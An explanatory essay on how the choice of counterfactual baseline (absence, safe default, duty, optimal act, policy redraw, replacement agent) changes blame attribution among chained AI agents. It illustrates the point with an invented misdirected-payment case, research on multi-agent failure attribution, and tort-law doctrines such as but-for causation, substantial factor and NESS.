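# Choosing the counterfactual baseline when assigning blame among cooperating AI agents

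## The problem: one harm, several agents

When several AI agents work on one task and the result harms someone, the people affected want to know which agents were at fault and how much. Most methods of answering compare what happened with what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. That imagined conduct is the counterfactual baseline. The agent might have done nothing, done its job properly, or done what a typical replacement would have done, and the choice among these can decide who gets the blame. Lawyers and philosophers have long worked on versions of this problem, mostly with human wrongdoers in mind, and game theorists have worked on the related problem of how to split a joint cost. Computer scientists are now studying how to assign blame in teams of language-model agents, which leave long written records of their failures.

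### Chains of agents

An AI agent is a language model inside software that lets it take actions such as searching the web, running code, sending messages or moving money. In a chain, several agents divide a job. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial report. One agent takes the request and splits it up, a second finds market news and company filings, a third extracts revenue and income from the filings, a fourth runs code to look for trends, and the first agent then writes the summary. A chain may also include an agent that checks the others' work and one that acts on the result.

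The agents may come from different makers. Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal in 2026, points out that a coordinating agent can pick specialists from several companies during a job, so no human chose that combination. This is an obvious concern for payments. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes pilot programs by Visa, J.P. Morgan's Kinexys and others for controlling transactions that agents carry out.

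Tomašev and colleagues warn that accountability in large systems of this sort runs into a "problem of many hands". In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems and traced each failure to its origin. The median error entered 18 percent of the way through the run and surfaced much later. In 72 percent of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88 percent of those no agent acted on it. So a failure may involve one agent that introduced the error, others that passed it on, and sometimes another that had the contrary evidence and did not act on it.

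Some caution is due because a language model did the annotating and most of the runs were failed attempts at benchmark questions, which injured nobody. But for 88 of the runs, humans had also labelled the decisive step, the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. In 37 of those, Wang and colleagues place the origin of the error earlier than that step. Both can be right, because the step where an error began may differ from the step where someone could still have rescued the run.

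Anyone who wants a single culprit therefore needs a convention. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges that several steps by several agents may each count as decisive, and takes the earliest, following its benchmark's annotation protocol. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, also consider roles. If a later agent is explicitly assigned to catch an upstream mistake and misses it, they attribute the failure to that agent, because the run could have recovered until then. Their expert annotators labelled 220 failed runs with the full record available and still disagreed at first. Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step.

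### The lost 90,000 dollars

In an invented case, a company owes a supplier 90,000 dollars and has a chain of agents handle the payment. Two research agents, R1 and R2, look up the supplier's bank account separately. Both report the same wrong account number at the same moment, and the account belongs to a thief. A checker, K, is supposed to compare any reported number with the supplier's signed contract, which shows the right one, but K approves the wrong number. An ordinary payment program then sends the money, and the company loses all of it.

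One report is enough to trigger the payment program, so a false number from either research agent would have sent the 90,000 dollars to the thief, whatever the other agent reported. Without a false report, the thief would have received nothing. Once triggered, the program pays unless K objects.

R1, R2 and K are the candidates for blame. The payment program is not, since it follows a fixed rule and exercises no judgment. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, draws a similar line between causes and background conditions: investigators of a forest fire normally take the oxygen in the air for granted and ask about the lightning or the arsonist. A different investigator could reasonably examine the program's "pay unless K objects" rule instead, but that would be a separate inquiry into the company that designed the chain.

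### What it means for an act to make a difference

The *outcome* is the event that needs explaining, and the explanation depends on how the event is described. For example, why a house burned down and why it burned down so fast are questions with different answers. In the invented case, the outcome is the loss of 90,000 dollars. If it were described instead as "a payment backed by two matching reports", it would be true that either research agent could have changed it by staying silent, but that wouldn't help the company.

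A *counterfactual* is a course of events that did not happen but would have followed from some change. For example, if the traveller had set an alarm, she would have caught the train. The *baseline* is that change, the conduct we imagine in place of the real act. If a night watchman sleeps through a burglary, he made no difference compared with having no watchman, but a watchman who stayed awake would have prevented it.

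A *but-for cause* is an act without which the harm would not have happened, if everything else had stayed the same. For example, a camper drops a match in a dry wood on a clear day, and without the match there would have been no fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes this as by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. The test works well for one wrongdoer, but with two or more, the way their acts combine also matters. Halpern uses a set of small cases to distinguish these combinations.

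*Joint necessity* is the easy case. For example, the wood may be so wet that it takes both a lightning strike and a dropped match to start a fire. If either were missing, there would be no fire, so each is a but-for cause.

In *overdetermination*, more than one cause is sufficient to produce the harm. For example, lightning strikes a dry forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned it. Because the forest would still have burned if only one of them had been absent, the but-for test, applied literally, finds that neither caused the fire, which few people will accept.

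*Preemption* looks similar, but only one agent causes the harm. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's gets there first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without her throw, so her throw fails the but-for test, yet by common sense she broke it and Billy did not. Halpern shows that a model must record whose rock hit, as well as who threw, to distinguish this case from two rocks landing together. Logs of AI agents need the same kind of detail. If the payment program had already sent the money on R1's report when R2's came in, R1's report would have caused the payment and R2's would not, and only a log with the right timestamps could show this.

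The invented case combines two of these patterns. The loss could happen only if at least one report was false and K let it through, which is joint necessity. Two reports were false when one would have been enough, which is overdetermination.

### Cause, responsibility, blame and liability

People use "responsible" for at least four different things, and arguments about AI agents often switch between them. One is being a *cause*, which an agent either is or isn't. Another is *degree of causal responsibility*, which can be higher or lower. In Halpern's example, each person who votes for the winner of an 11–0 election is a cause of the victory, but is less responsible for it than if the vote had been 6–5. Neither depends on what the agent knew.

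*Blame* also depends on what the agent knew or should have known, and what its duty was. Halpern describes a doctor whose drug kills a patient. The doctor caused the death and may bear full causal responsibility for it, but perhaps deserves no blame if he had no idea that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Agents can also carry blame for a death they did not cause. Suppose ten marksmen in a firing squad shoot, only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The one with live bullets is the sole cause and has all the causal responsibility. Halpern's measure of blame averages an agent's responsibility over the situations it considers possible, so each of the ten carries one tenth of the blame.

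Suppose R1 took the number from a forgery that would have fooled anyone, while R2 ignored a fraud warning in its input. Most people would blame R2 more, even though both agents stand in the same causal position. What an AI agent "knew" is hard to define, but the log can serve as a rough substitute. Wang and colleagues, for instance, recorded whether an agent acknowledged the contrary evidence, had it in its input without mentioning it, or never received it.

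*Liability* is a legal consequence, usually a duty to pay, and it falls on people and organisations. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) explains a statement on AI harms by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a body that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology. The taskforce's position is that an AI tool cannot be liable because it has no legal personality. Causation in fact is also only the first of the law's two causal requirements. The second, proximate cause, excludes harms that are too remote or too freakish, among others. A party can also be liable without having done anything wrong. In one of the taskforce's examples, a hospital trust uses a diagnostic tool that is defective through the developer's fault. The trust is still liable to the injured patient, though it can then seek a contribution from the developer. So the company would not yet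 know whom to sue even if K were found to have caused the loss.

The research literature distinguishes these words differently. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) uses "blame" for an agent's share of the gap between how well a team did and how well it could have done, regardless of what the agent knew, which is closer to a degree of causal responsibility. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) reserves "responsibility" for an agent that had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome no matter what the others did. By that definition, K alone is responsible for the lost money, because K could have blocked the payment whatever R1 and R2 reported, and neither of them could have prevented the loss alone. That seems a strange conclusion to give a company, since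 R1 and R2 supplied the false number.

### Three rules and one missing ingredient

There are three main rules for allocating fault in a case like this. The but-for test, which lawyers have modified to fix its flaws, counts an act as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The degree of responsibility, which Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern introduced in 2004, grades each cause by how many other things would have to change before that act became decisive. The Shapley share, from cooperative game theory, divides the whole harm among the agents. Each agent's share is the harm it adds by switching from its baseline to its actual act, averaged over all the orders in which the agents could switch.

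All of them need someone to say what the agents would have done instead. If K had been absent, the payment program would have received no objection and paid, and the money would still be gone. If K had done its job, it would have compared the number with the contract and objected, and the company would have kept its 90,000 dollars. The log and the test are the same in both comparisons, but K makes no difference in the first and all the difference in the second, only because the investigator chose a different alternative to K's actual behavior. K's maker would say that the company ended up no worse off than it would have been with no checker, and the company would answer that it installed a checker precisely to stop this kind of payment.

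The baseline matters less for the research agents when each is considered individually. Whether R1 stays silent or reports the right number, R2's false report still sends the money to the thief, and the same is true with R1 and R2 swapped. Since the loss also occurs without K, removing any one of the three agents doesn't prevent it, and under the plain but-for test none of them is a cause. If the baseline is instead that the agent does its duty, K is the only but-for cause, and the two agents that reported the thief's account still do not count as causes.

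The counterfactual can be hard to establish even after a baseline has been chosen. The law firm Freshfields, summarising the taskforce's statement, notes that the but-for test is generally flexible enough for AI, but that when a system is opaque, a court may be unable to establish what would have happened. Srinivasan argues that when a chain of agents spans more than one company, a claimant has almost no way to show which agent caused the harm without a record of what passed between them at each handoff.

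Better logs would not remove the disagreement over K, however, because published methods use different baselines. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating incidents in multi-agent systems, measures an agent's effect by replaying the run with the agent suppressed, so anything downstream receives nothing from it. Triantafyllou and colleagues compare what each agent did with the best it could have done while the others behaved as they did. For the same complete log of the lost payment, the first method puts K's individual effect at zero and the second at $90,000.

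## What to put in place of an agent's act

K's two scores, zero and 90,000 dollars, are consistent because each measures K's approval against a different alternative. Philosophers who call causation *contrastive* think every causal claim means that one act rather than another caused one outcome rather than another, even when the speaker leaves the alternatives unstated. Schaffer (2011), in *Contrastive Causation in the Law*, argues that courts already reason this way when they replace the defendant's breach with lawful conduct and ask whether the plaintiff would have fared better.

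*Contrastive Causation in Genetics and in Physics* (Weber and De Bal, 2015) uses Schaffer's example of a lifeguard who naps on duty while a boy drowns to show that whether an act caused an outcome depends on the alternative it is compared with. The nap caused the drowning if the alternative was paying attention, but not if it was going off to smoke a cigarette, because the boy would have drowned then too. A court would not use the cigarette comparison, since leaving the pool is also a breach of duty. The outcome needs an alternative as well. If an unlicensed practitioner operates on a man who then dies, it matters whether the man would otherwise have died that day or lived another 40 years.

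For the lost payment, suppose that K passes half of the false account numbers it sees and that a typical checker on the market catches 90 percent. The table shows how much the probability of the loss falls when we switch one agent at a time to each of six baselines and leave the other two as they were. The loss was certain in the actual run, so a fall of 1 means that the switch would have prevented it.

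| Baseline | What K does instead | Fall in chance of loss if R1 switches | Fall in chance of loss if K switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | Nothing, as K is not in the chain | 0 | 0 |
| Safe default | Holds the payment | 0 | 1 |
| Duty-compliant conduct | Compares the number with the contract and objects | 0 | 1 |
| Optimal act | Whatever best prevents the loss | 0 | 1 |
| Fresh draw from own policy | Checks again, with an even chance of objecting | 0 | 0.5 |
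| Replacement agent | A typical checker takes K's place | 0 | 0.9 |

R2's figures are the same as R1's because either false report alone was enough to lose the money. Silencing both agents would have saved it, but a comparison that changes one agent's act at a time doesn't include that case.

### Taking the agent away

An investigator can use the absence baseline to find out whether the agent's presence mattered at all. Moore (2003), in *For What Must We Pay?*, describes a moral view built on this baseline, in which our most basic obligation is not to make the world worse than it would have been without our actions. The investigator only has to know what the rest of the system does without the agent's output, which is often easy to test.

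Whether removing K changes the outcome depends on how somebody else wrote the payment program. The program pays unless K objects, so removing K changes nothing. If the program had instead waited for K's approval, removing K would have stopped the payment, and K would be a but-for cause of the loss, even though K's conduct is identical in both versions.

The absence baseline also fails for any agent that the whole system depends on. Without the coordinating agent that hands out the work, there is no search, report or payment, so the baseline makes the coordinator a but-for cause of every harm the chain does, however well the coordinator did its job.

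### A safe default

Instead of removing the agent, a designer can replace its act with one specified harmless act, such as "report nothing" for R1 and "hold the payment" for K. The designer then asks whether the harm would have happened if the agent had done that instead.

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error from one shared reward, use defaults of this kind to work out which program earned the reward. *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier method called *difference rewards*. It takes the team's actual reward and subtracts the reward the team would have received if one agent had taken a default action and the others had acted as they did. If the reward is minus the dollars lost, and K's default is to hold the payment, K's difference reward is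 −90,000 − 0 = −90,000. If K's default is to approve, it is −90,000 − (−90,000) = 0. The paper extends the method by giving default actions to whole sets of agents, because cooperating agents are not independent. With silence as the default, the set containing R1 and R2 scores −90,000, although each of them scores zero alone.

A default is useful only if it is safe in the situation at hand, and inaction often isn't. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a self-driving car that finds a stationary car in its lane. The driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over, and the crash is eight seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence and injures Bob, though much less severely than if it had done nothing. The manufacturer allowed the system only those two options and can argue that the car chose the better one. Bob says it could also have alerted him,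 because he could have swerved around the obstacle in time. Their dispute is about which alternatives should count, since they agree on what happened.

Holding a payment can also cause harm. If the 90,000 dollars were for a hospital's oxygen supply, a checker that held every payment would endanger patients.

### Doing the job, or doing the best possible

An investigator using the duty-compliant baseline asks whether the harm would have happened if the agent had done its job. Of the six baselines, this is the closest to the law's reasonable-conduct standard. The investigator needs to know what the agent's duty was and what would have happened if it had complied. This is easy for K, whose duty was to compare the number with the signed contract. If K's only duty had been to confirm that the number had the right count of digits, K would have complied, and there would be no difference between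 what it did and what it should have done.

The baseline is harder to choose when a duty is vague. Suppose K's instructions had just told it to verify the account. K could have looked at the contract, or it could have called the phone number on the invoice, which the thief had also forged. Only the first check would have saved the money, so whether K is a but-for cause depends on which reasonable check we put in place of what it did. Gilboa (2019), in *Multiple Reasonable Behaviors Cases*, calls this *causal underdetermination* and argues that courts mistake it for a lack of causation, which lets negligent defendants escape liability.

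One of Gilboa's remedies is to combine the alternatives. Suppose the chance of injury would have been 0.6 under one reasonable act and 0.2 under another. Civil courts require a probability above 0.5 that the injury would have been avoided, so the defendant counts as a cause under the second comparison (0.8) but not under the first (0.4). If the two acts are weighted equally, the combined chance of avoiding the injury is 0.6, and the defendant counts as a cause. Different weights might suit an agent that nearly always phones.

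The optimal-act baseline is used to judge whether the agent could have prevented the harm, or how far it fell short of the best it could do. Triantafyllou and colleagues use this standard in their blame model. It requires the most knowledge, since an investigator must list every act available to the agent and predict the outcome of each. It can also require foresight that no agent had. If the thief had forged the signed contract as well, K would have done its duty by approving the payment, but the best act in hindsight would still have been to hold it.

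There may be no single best act. K could have held the payment, corrected the number or asked a human. All three would have stopped the thief, but only the correction would have paid the supplier on time, so they tie only if late payment doesn't matter. For R1, every possible report ties, because given what R2 and K did, no report would have changed the loss. R1's false report therefore counts as optimal.

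### A fresh draw from the agent's own policy

A language model may respond differently when given the same input twice. Its *policy* is the rule that sets how likely it is to take each action in each situation. An investigator can replace the agent's act with a new draw from this policy to see whether the act made a difference compared with what the agent typically does. The investigator can estimate this by running the agent many times on the same input, and doesn't need a statement of the agent's duties.

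COMA, another training method for teams of agents, uses this kind of baseline. It holds the other agents' actions fixed and averages the values of all the actions open to an agent, weighted by how likely its policy was to choose each one. It then subtracts that average from the value of the action the agent took. K's approval is worth −90,000 dollars and the average for its possible actions is −45,000, so the approval scores −45,000.

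Redrawing an act from the agent's own usual behavior makes sense for training, where the aim is to make its better-than-usual acts more frequent. As a measure of blame, it is seriously flawed because it can blame a reliable agent more than an unreliable one for the same mistake. A checker that approves every false number would approve the same one again, so redrawing its act changes nothing and it gets no blame. A checker that catches 99 percent of false numbers but misses this one would almost certainly catch it on a second try, so it gets a score of 0.99 and is blamed for nearly the whole loss.

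Averaging over many cases does not fix this. If a checker passes a share p of false numbers, each failure scores 1 − p, so its failures contribute an average of p(1 − p) per false number. That is 0.25 for K, about 0.01 for the excellent checker and zero for the worthless one.

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, leave the choice of baseline policy open. It can be uniformly random behaviour, a fixed reference policy or the agent's own policy, which they use in training. Their method divides credit among the steps of a single agent's run. It replaces the actions at some steps with actions drawn from the baseline policy. At the other steps, the agent repeats its recorded action as long as the situation matches the record, and draws a new action from its own policy if the situation has changed. This last rule matters for the lost payment too, because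 R1's zero in the table assumes that K would have approved in any case. A checker that saw two different account numbers might have become suspicious.

To show how much the baseline matters, Li, Lee and Bareinboim scored one successful 13-step run in a small grid world, where an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Against a random baseline, credit is spread almost evenly, because a mistake at any step could ruin the run. It tapers off after the door opens, when even a random agent might reach the goal by chance. Against a baseline that heads straight for the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door get roughly zero credit, since the baseline would have taken them anyway. The credit is split equally among picking up the key, opening the door and the moves in the first room that the baseline cannot reproduce. This is a toy problem with one agent and no harm, but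 the run was the same both times, so only the baseline can explain the difference.

### A replacement agent

A company choosing a supplier may care most whether another agent would have done better. If a typical checker catches 90 percent of false numbers, replacing K with one cuts the chance of loss by 0.9, or 81,000 dollars on average. A checker that approves everything would also score 0.9, so a consistently bad agent still gets blamed under this baseline.

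Comparing a checker with its likely replacement can excuse poor performance that is common across the industry. If every checker on the market missed most forgeries, none would look much worse than its replacement. The 90 percent figure is also an average over many cases and may be wrong for this one. If most commercial checkers run on the same model, they may all miss the same forgery.

People can also disagree about what the replacement should be. Beckers and colleagues describe a hospital whose system for reading brain scans is more accurate overall than human doctors, but misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares the system's reading of this scan with that of a human doctor, who would probably have caught the tumour. The hospital replies that using the system for all scans is the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with other outcomes that could have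 occurred under that policy.

### Definitions of harm need a default too

So far the harm has been obvious, because the company lost 90,000 dollars. Attempts to define harm in general involve the same choice of baseline. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest. The second cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Eighty percent survive under either treatment, but doctors prefer the first because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

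To capture this, Richens and colleagues measure harm against a *default action*. They take how well off the patient would have been under the default, subtract how well off the patient actually is, and count any negative result as zero. When the default's outcome is uncertain, they average over the possibilities. With no treatment as the default and survival worth 1, the first treatment's expected harm is 0. The second's is 0.1, because half of the 20 percent it kills would have recovered untreated.

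Beckers and colleagues object that this excuses anyone who takes the default action. Suppose a doctor prescribes what the guidelines recommend and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. The doctor has clearly harmed the patient, but if following the guidelines is the default, the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues discuss nearly the same case and choose no treatment as the default, which gives the right answer. They offer no general method for choosing a default, and consider it part of the question.

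Beckers and colleagues instead use a *default utility*, a level of well-being against which to judge the outcome. An act harms someone if it leaves them below that level and causes them to be worse off than some alternative act would have. For example, suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. This doesn't harm Robin if he had no reason to expect the clubs. It does harm him if he is Batman's caddy and Batman, a professional golfer, has bought him clubs at the start of every season. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), a companion paper, also uses the default to limit the amount of harm. If the customary tip is 20 percent, a waiter who gets nothing has lost 20 percent, even if the customer could have left 50.

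A default utility is good at separating harms from missed favours. It is less useful for assigning blame among several agents, because it concerns what the company could expect and not what K should have done. That still requires comparing acts, and Beckers and colleagues accept any alternative act that would have turned out better. In practice, their approach is close to the optimal-act baseline.

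### When the agent did nothing

K contributed to the loss by failing to object, which is why its score changes so much from one baseline to another. When an agent does something harmful, such as sending a false report, removing the act leaves a fairly definite alternative. But if the agent failed to act, removing its conduct leaves the same inaction, so its score is zero whatever its job was. To get a different score, one has to specify an act to put in place of the inaction, and there are usually many to choose from.

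Richens and colleagues give two cases that show how the natural default can depend on an agent's duty, even when the conduct and the death are exactly alike. In the first, guidelines require a doctor to give a treatment, but the doctor does nothing and the patient dies. The natural default is to treat, so the expected harm is above zero. In the second, a bystander with no duty of care does nothing and the patient dies. The natural default is not to treat, so the harm is zero.

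Without some limit, too many omissions also count as causes. If I promise to water my neighbour's plants but forget, and they die, anyone else on the street could also have saved them. Similarly, an optimal-act baseline might implicate a translation agent that never handled the payment but had access to the company's email and could have sent a warning. A duty baseline excludes that agent because it had no duty to send one.

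Some legal theorists avoid the problem by denying that omissions are causes. Gilboa cites Moore for this view, and Hart and Honoré for the opposite one, that an omission describes a real state of affairs and can be a cause. Alexander (2011), in *Michael Moore and the Mysteries of Causation in the Law*, notes that Moore substitutes counterfactual dependence for causation in these cases, and argues that the results are counterintuitive. The substitution wouldn't help K's investigator much, because asking whether the loss depended on K's failure to act still requires deciding what K would have done.

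Even an agreed baseline may not settle a case of omission. Richens and colleagues imagine a soldier drowning in a river while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot only if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot only if he doesn't. The officer stays put and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. Richens and colleagues conclude that the officer did no harm, since the soldier would have died either way. They read the definition of Beckers and colleagues as implying that he did, because it lets us imagine the rescue while holding fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter never fired. Both sides compare staying put with attempting a rescue, but they disagree about what else may change when we imagine the rescue.

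### Can a baseline be purely factual?

Lawyers conventionally treat causation in fact as a question of evidence and leave policy to later stages, such as proximate cause. The legal scholar Richard Wright defends a strict version of this view, in which the causal inquiry is factual and empirical. Broadbent (2009), in *Fact and Law in the Causal Inquiry*, argues that this cannot work because no single test of causation handles every case, so courts make a legal choice about which test to use in which circumstances. The same facts could produce a different result if the legal rule for choosing a test were different.

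Broadbent also gives an example in which the but-for test finds too many causes. Jane is walking home along the pavement, very drunk, in a country where this breaches a duty to other road users. Richard's car swerves off the road and hits her. The collision would not have happened without her drunken walk, so her breach passes the but-for test along with his swerve, though intuitively only Richard caused the injury. Broadbent's solution is to use the law to choose the scenario to compare with the actual one, and the evidence to establish whether the breach is a difference between the two. In the right comparison, Jane still walks home drunk and Richard stays on the road.

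Richard's lawyer could propose a different scenario, in which Richard still swerves but Jane has stayed off the streets. K's maker could likewise propose one in which R1 and R2 both reported the right number and K approved it without looking. In that scenario the company keeps its money even though K is just as careless, so K's carelessness is not what differs from the actual case. The company would prefer a scenario in which K reads the contract. No log can settle which scenario is appropriate, and I think Broadbent is right that this part of the dispute is not about evidence.

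Not every baseline is a moral standard. In Weber and De Bal's guinea pig example, a gene pair's effect on coat color also depends on the comparison. Animals with the gene pairs BB or Bb are black, and those with bb are white, so having BB makes a difference compared with having bb but not compared with having Bb. Similarly, an engineer can remove K, run it again or replace it with a competitor, and measure what happens without any view about what K owed the company. Using one of those measurements to assign blame does require a norm.

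Norms also come in more than one kind. Kaiserman proposes that one event causes another if the second would not have happened had a *default event* replaced the first, where norms determine the default. He points to experiments in which people's causal judgments respond to statistical norms, about what usually happens, and to functional norms, about what a thing is for. The two kinds conflict in K's case. Passing a false number is statistically normal for K, which does so half the time, but it violates the functional norm for a checker.

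An investigator could pick whichever baseline gives the desired answer. Beckers and colleagues criticise Richens and colleagues on similar grounds, for letting the modeller decide which causal routes from an act to its outcome count. But the default utility that Beckers and colleagues use is just as open to choice, which they call a feature. The company has a partial defence, because before anyone knew that this payment would go wrong, it had told K to compare every number with the signed contract. K's maker can still argue that the instruction was unreasonable, but it will have trouble arguing that the company invented it to win the case.

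## The but-for test in tort law and its repairs

Tort law decides when a wrongdoer must compensate the person injured, and its usual baseline is what the defendant should have done. *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts* (Robertson, 2009) breaks the but-for test for negligence into four steps. The court identifies the injury, then the allegedly negligent conduct. It imagines correcting that conduct just enough to make it lawful, with everything else unchanged, and asks whether the plaintiff would probably have avoided the injury. The plaintiff has the burden of proof.

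Robertson thinks the but-for test suits the law because people already reason this way. Someone who drops a shoe and asks "Did I wake you?" wants to know whether you would otherwise still be asleep. The test goes wrong in only a small class of cases, but that class includes cases where agents have overlapping jobs, as R1 and R2 do.

### What the court corrects

Suppose a speeding driver hits a pedestrian and says he couldn't have stopped in time even at a safe speed. To test this, the jury imagines him driving on the same road at a safe speed. It doesn't imagine the road without him, because then every driver who hit someone would be a cause of the injury, however well he drove.

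CALI's casebook *Negligence* includes an Oregon case decided on this point. Gary Garrison was emptying rubbish from his pickup at a county waste station when he fell 14.5 feet over an unfenced edge and was badly hurt. He could not have fallen there if the county had never built the station, but one of his claims was that the county should have put up a warning sign, so the court asked what a sign would have changed. Garrison and his wife had testified that they knew about the drop and had talked about being careful. The claim failed because they would have learned nothing new from a sign.

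Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, calls the part of the conduct to correct its *tortious aspect*. The earlier scholars Robert Keeton and Leon Green preferred to ask whether the defendant's conduct as a whole, such as driving the car, contributed to the injury. They left to a later rule whether the harm was of the kind that made the conduct dangerous. Their test is close to the absence baseline and has the same weakness. Almost everyone involved meets it, so liability depends almost entirely on the later rule. Wright says the courts have clearly rejected their test.

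### When more than one act would have been careful

Correcting the conduct "just enough" is difficult when the defendant could have complied in several ways. Gilboa discusses a California case, *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), in which a father and his young son drowned in a hotel pool. State law required the hotel to provide a lifeguard or put up a sign saying there was none, and the hotel had done neither. The sign is the smaller correction, but it probably would not have saved them, whereas a lifeguard probably would have.

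The California Supreme Court refused to let the hotel use the sign as its baseline. Otherwise, a hotel that ignored both requirements could limit its liability to the lesser failure, and the lifeguard requirement would mean little. The court also made the hotel prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths. Gilboa quotes a later California decision, *Castro v. San Diego Gas & Electric*, for a rule much more favorable to defendants: if the defendant rebuts causation on one theory of negligence, it doesn't matter that another theory survives.

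The same dispute could arise over a checker that was told only to verify the account and could have either phoned the forged number or read the contract. The *Haft* court could choose between the alternatives because it saw the lifeguard as the law's main requirement, but a one-line instruction to an agent may not include such a ranking.

### Two fires

In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), sparks from a railway engine started a fire that merged with another of unknown origin and burned the plaintiff's property. Suppose instead that two railways each carelessly started one of the fires, and that either fire alone would have destroyed the property.

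The first railway asks the court to imagine that its engine had been in good order. The second railway's fire would still have burned the house, so the first railway is not a but-for cause. The second railway makes the same argument about the first. Both escape liability, although the house would still be standing if both had taken care. The owner would have been better off if only one railway had been careless, because that railway would have been liable.

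The court compares each railway with lawful conduct, which is the right baseline. The trouble comes from keeping everything else unchanged, including the other railway's wrong, which each can then use as an excuse. The court can know everything that happened and still find no but-for cause. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), by contrast, the problem was missing evidence. Two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and a pellet hit his eye. The pellet came from one gun, but nobody could prove which, so the California Supreme Court held both hunters liable. A complete record would have shown who hit him, just as a complete log can show which agent sent a message.

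### Substantial factor

The *Anderson* court held the railway liable because its fire was a "material or substantial element" in the damage. The law professor Jeremiah Smith had proposed the idea of a *substantial factor* in 1912 for a different purpose, to decide how far liability should extend for harms that a defendant had caused. The American Law Institute then put it into its Restatements, influential summaries of the common law. Under the Second Restatement, negligence could be a substantial factor if it set one force in motion while another was also operating, and each was sufficient to cause the harm.

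Robertson thinks this rule is useful when courts apply it strictly. In one Florida case, two bullets hit a policeman a split second apart and killed him. One went through a supposedly bulletproof vest into his chest, and the other hit his abdomen, which the vest didn't cover. The vest's maker argued that he would have died anyway. The appeal court rejected that argument about factual causation but found for the maker on other grounds.

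The substantial-factor test is vague because nobody has defined "substantial". The torts scholar Dan Dobbs called it "not so much a test as an incantation". Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, complains that Massachusetts courts had begun to use it in any case with several defendants or causes, including cases where the but-for test works well. Two years later the state's highest court changed course and held that but-for is the right standard in most cases, even when there are several alleged causes (Garmisa, 2021).

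The Restatement's wording also covered only "actively operating" forces, which Wright shows is too narrow. Suppose a chain can hold 200 pounds, but Bob lets a link rust until it can hold only 150. Carol knows the original limit but not about the rust. She hangs 220 pounds on the chain, and it breaks. If Bob had maintained the chain, Carol's load would still have broken it. If Carol had kept to 200 pounds, the rusty link would still have broken. So neither Bob's neglect nor Carol's overloading is a but-for cause, and because rust is not an active force, neither is a substantial factor. The result for Carol depends on the baseline. If she had hung nothing, the chain would have held, so she is a but-for cause against the absence baseline.

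### Section 27 and the polluted creek

The Third Restatement abandons the phrase "substantial factor". Its section 26 states the but-for test, and section 27 adds a rule for *multiple sufficient causes*. If several acts occur, and each would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time without the others, each counts as a factual cause. For the two railways, the court removes the second fire and asks whether the house would have survived if the first railway had been careful. It would have, so the first railway's carelessness is a factual cause. The court then does the same for the second railway, removing the first fire.

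This is much clearer, but it doesn't fit harms that need many contributors. In *Warren v. Parkhurst* (1904), 26 mills each discharged a "merely nominal" amount of sewage into a creek, and together they made it stink so badly that the plaintiff's land was useless. Robertson supposes that 20 mills would have been enough to cause the stink. If one mill stops, 25 remain and the creek still stinks. If the other 25 stop, the remaining mill does no harm. Each mill is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient, although it is absurd to say that none polluted the creek.

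A comment on section 27 addresses this by counting an act as a cause if it is necessary to at least one "causal set", even if the act could not have produced the harm alone. Each mill belongs to a set of 20 that would not have been enough without it. Weigand objects that this dilutes causation, since a defendant can now be a cause without being necessary or sufficient for the harm. Robertson reports that he could find no court decision using the approach.

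### The NESS test

The idea of a causal set comes from the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which Wright developed in 1985 from earlier work by Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, an act is a cause if it belongs to some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm but would not have been sufficient without the act.

To apply the test to the first fire, an investigator lists conditions that were together enough to burn the house, such as the first fire, dry fuel, oxygen and a house in its path. The second fire is not on the list, so the remaining conditions are not enough without the first fire, and the first fire counts as a cause. Requiring each condition to be necessary to its list excludes irrelevant facts. Wright imagines that the person who started the fire had a pink ribbon in her hair. The ribbon is not a cause, because any list that includes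 it would be enough without it.

Everything on the list must also have happened. Suppose the first fire burned the house down before the second arrived. A list for the second fire would have to include the house still standing when that fire reached it, but the house was already gone. The second fire is therefore not a cause, even though it would have destroyed the house an hour later. The but-for test can't make this distinction, because under it neither fire is a cause, whether they arrive together or one after the other.

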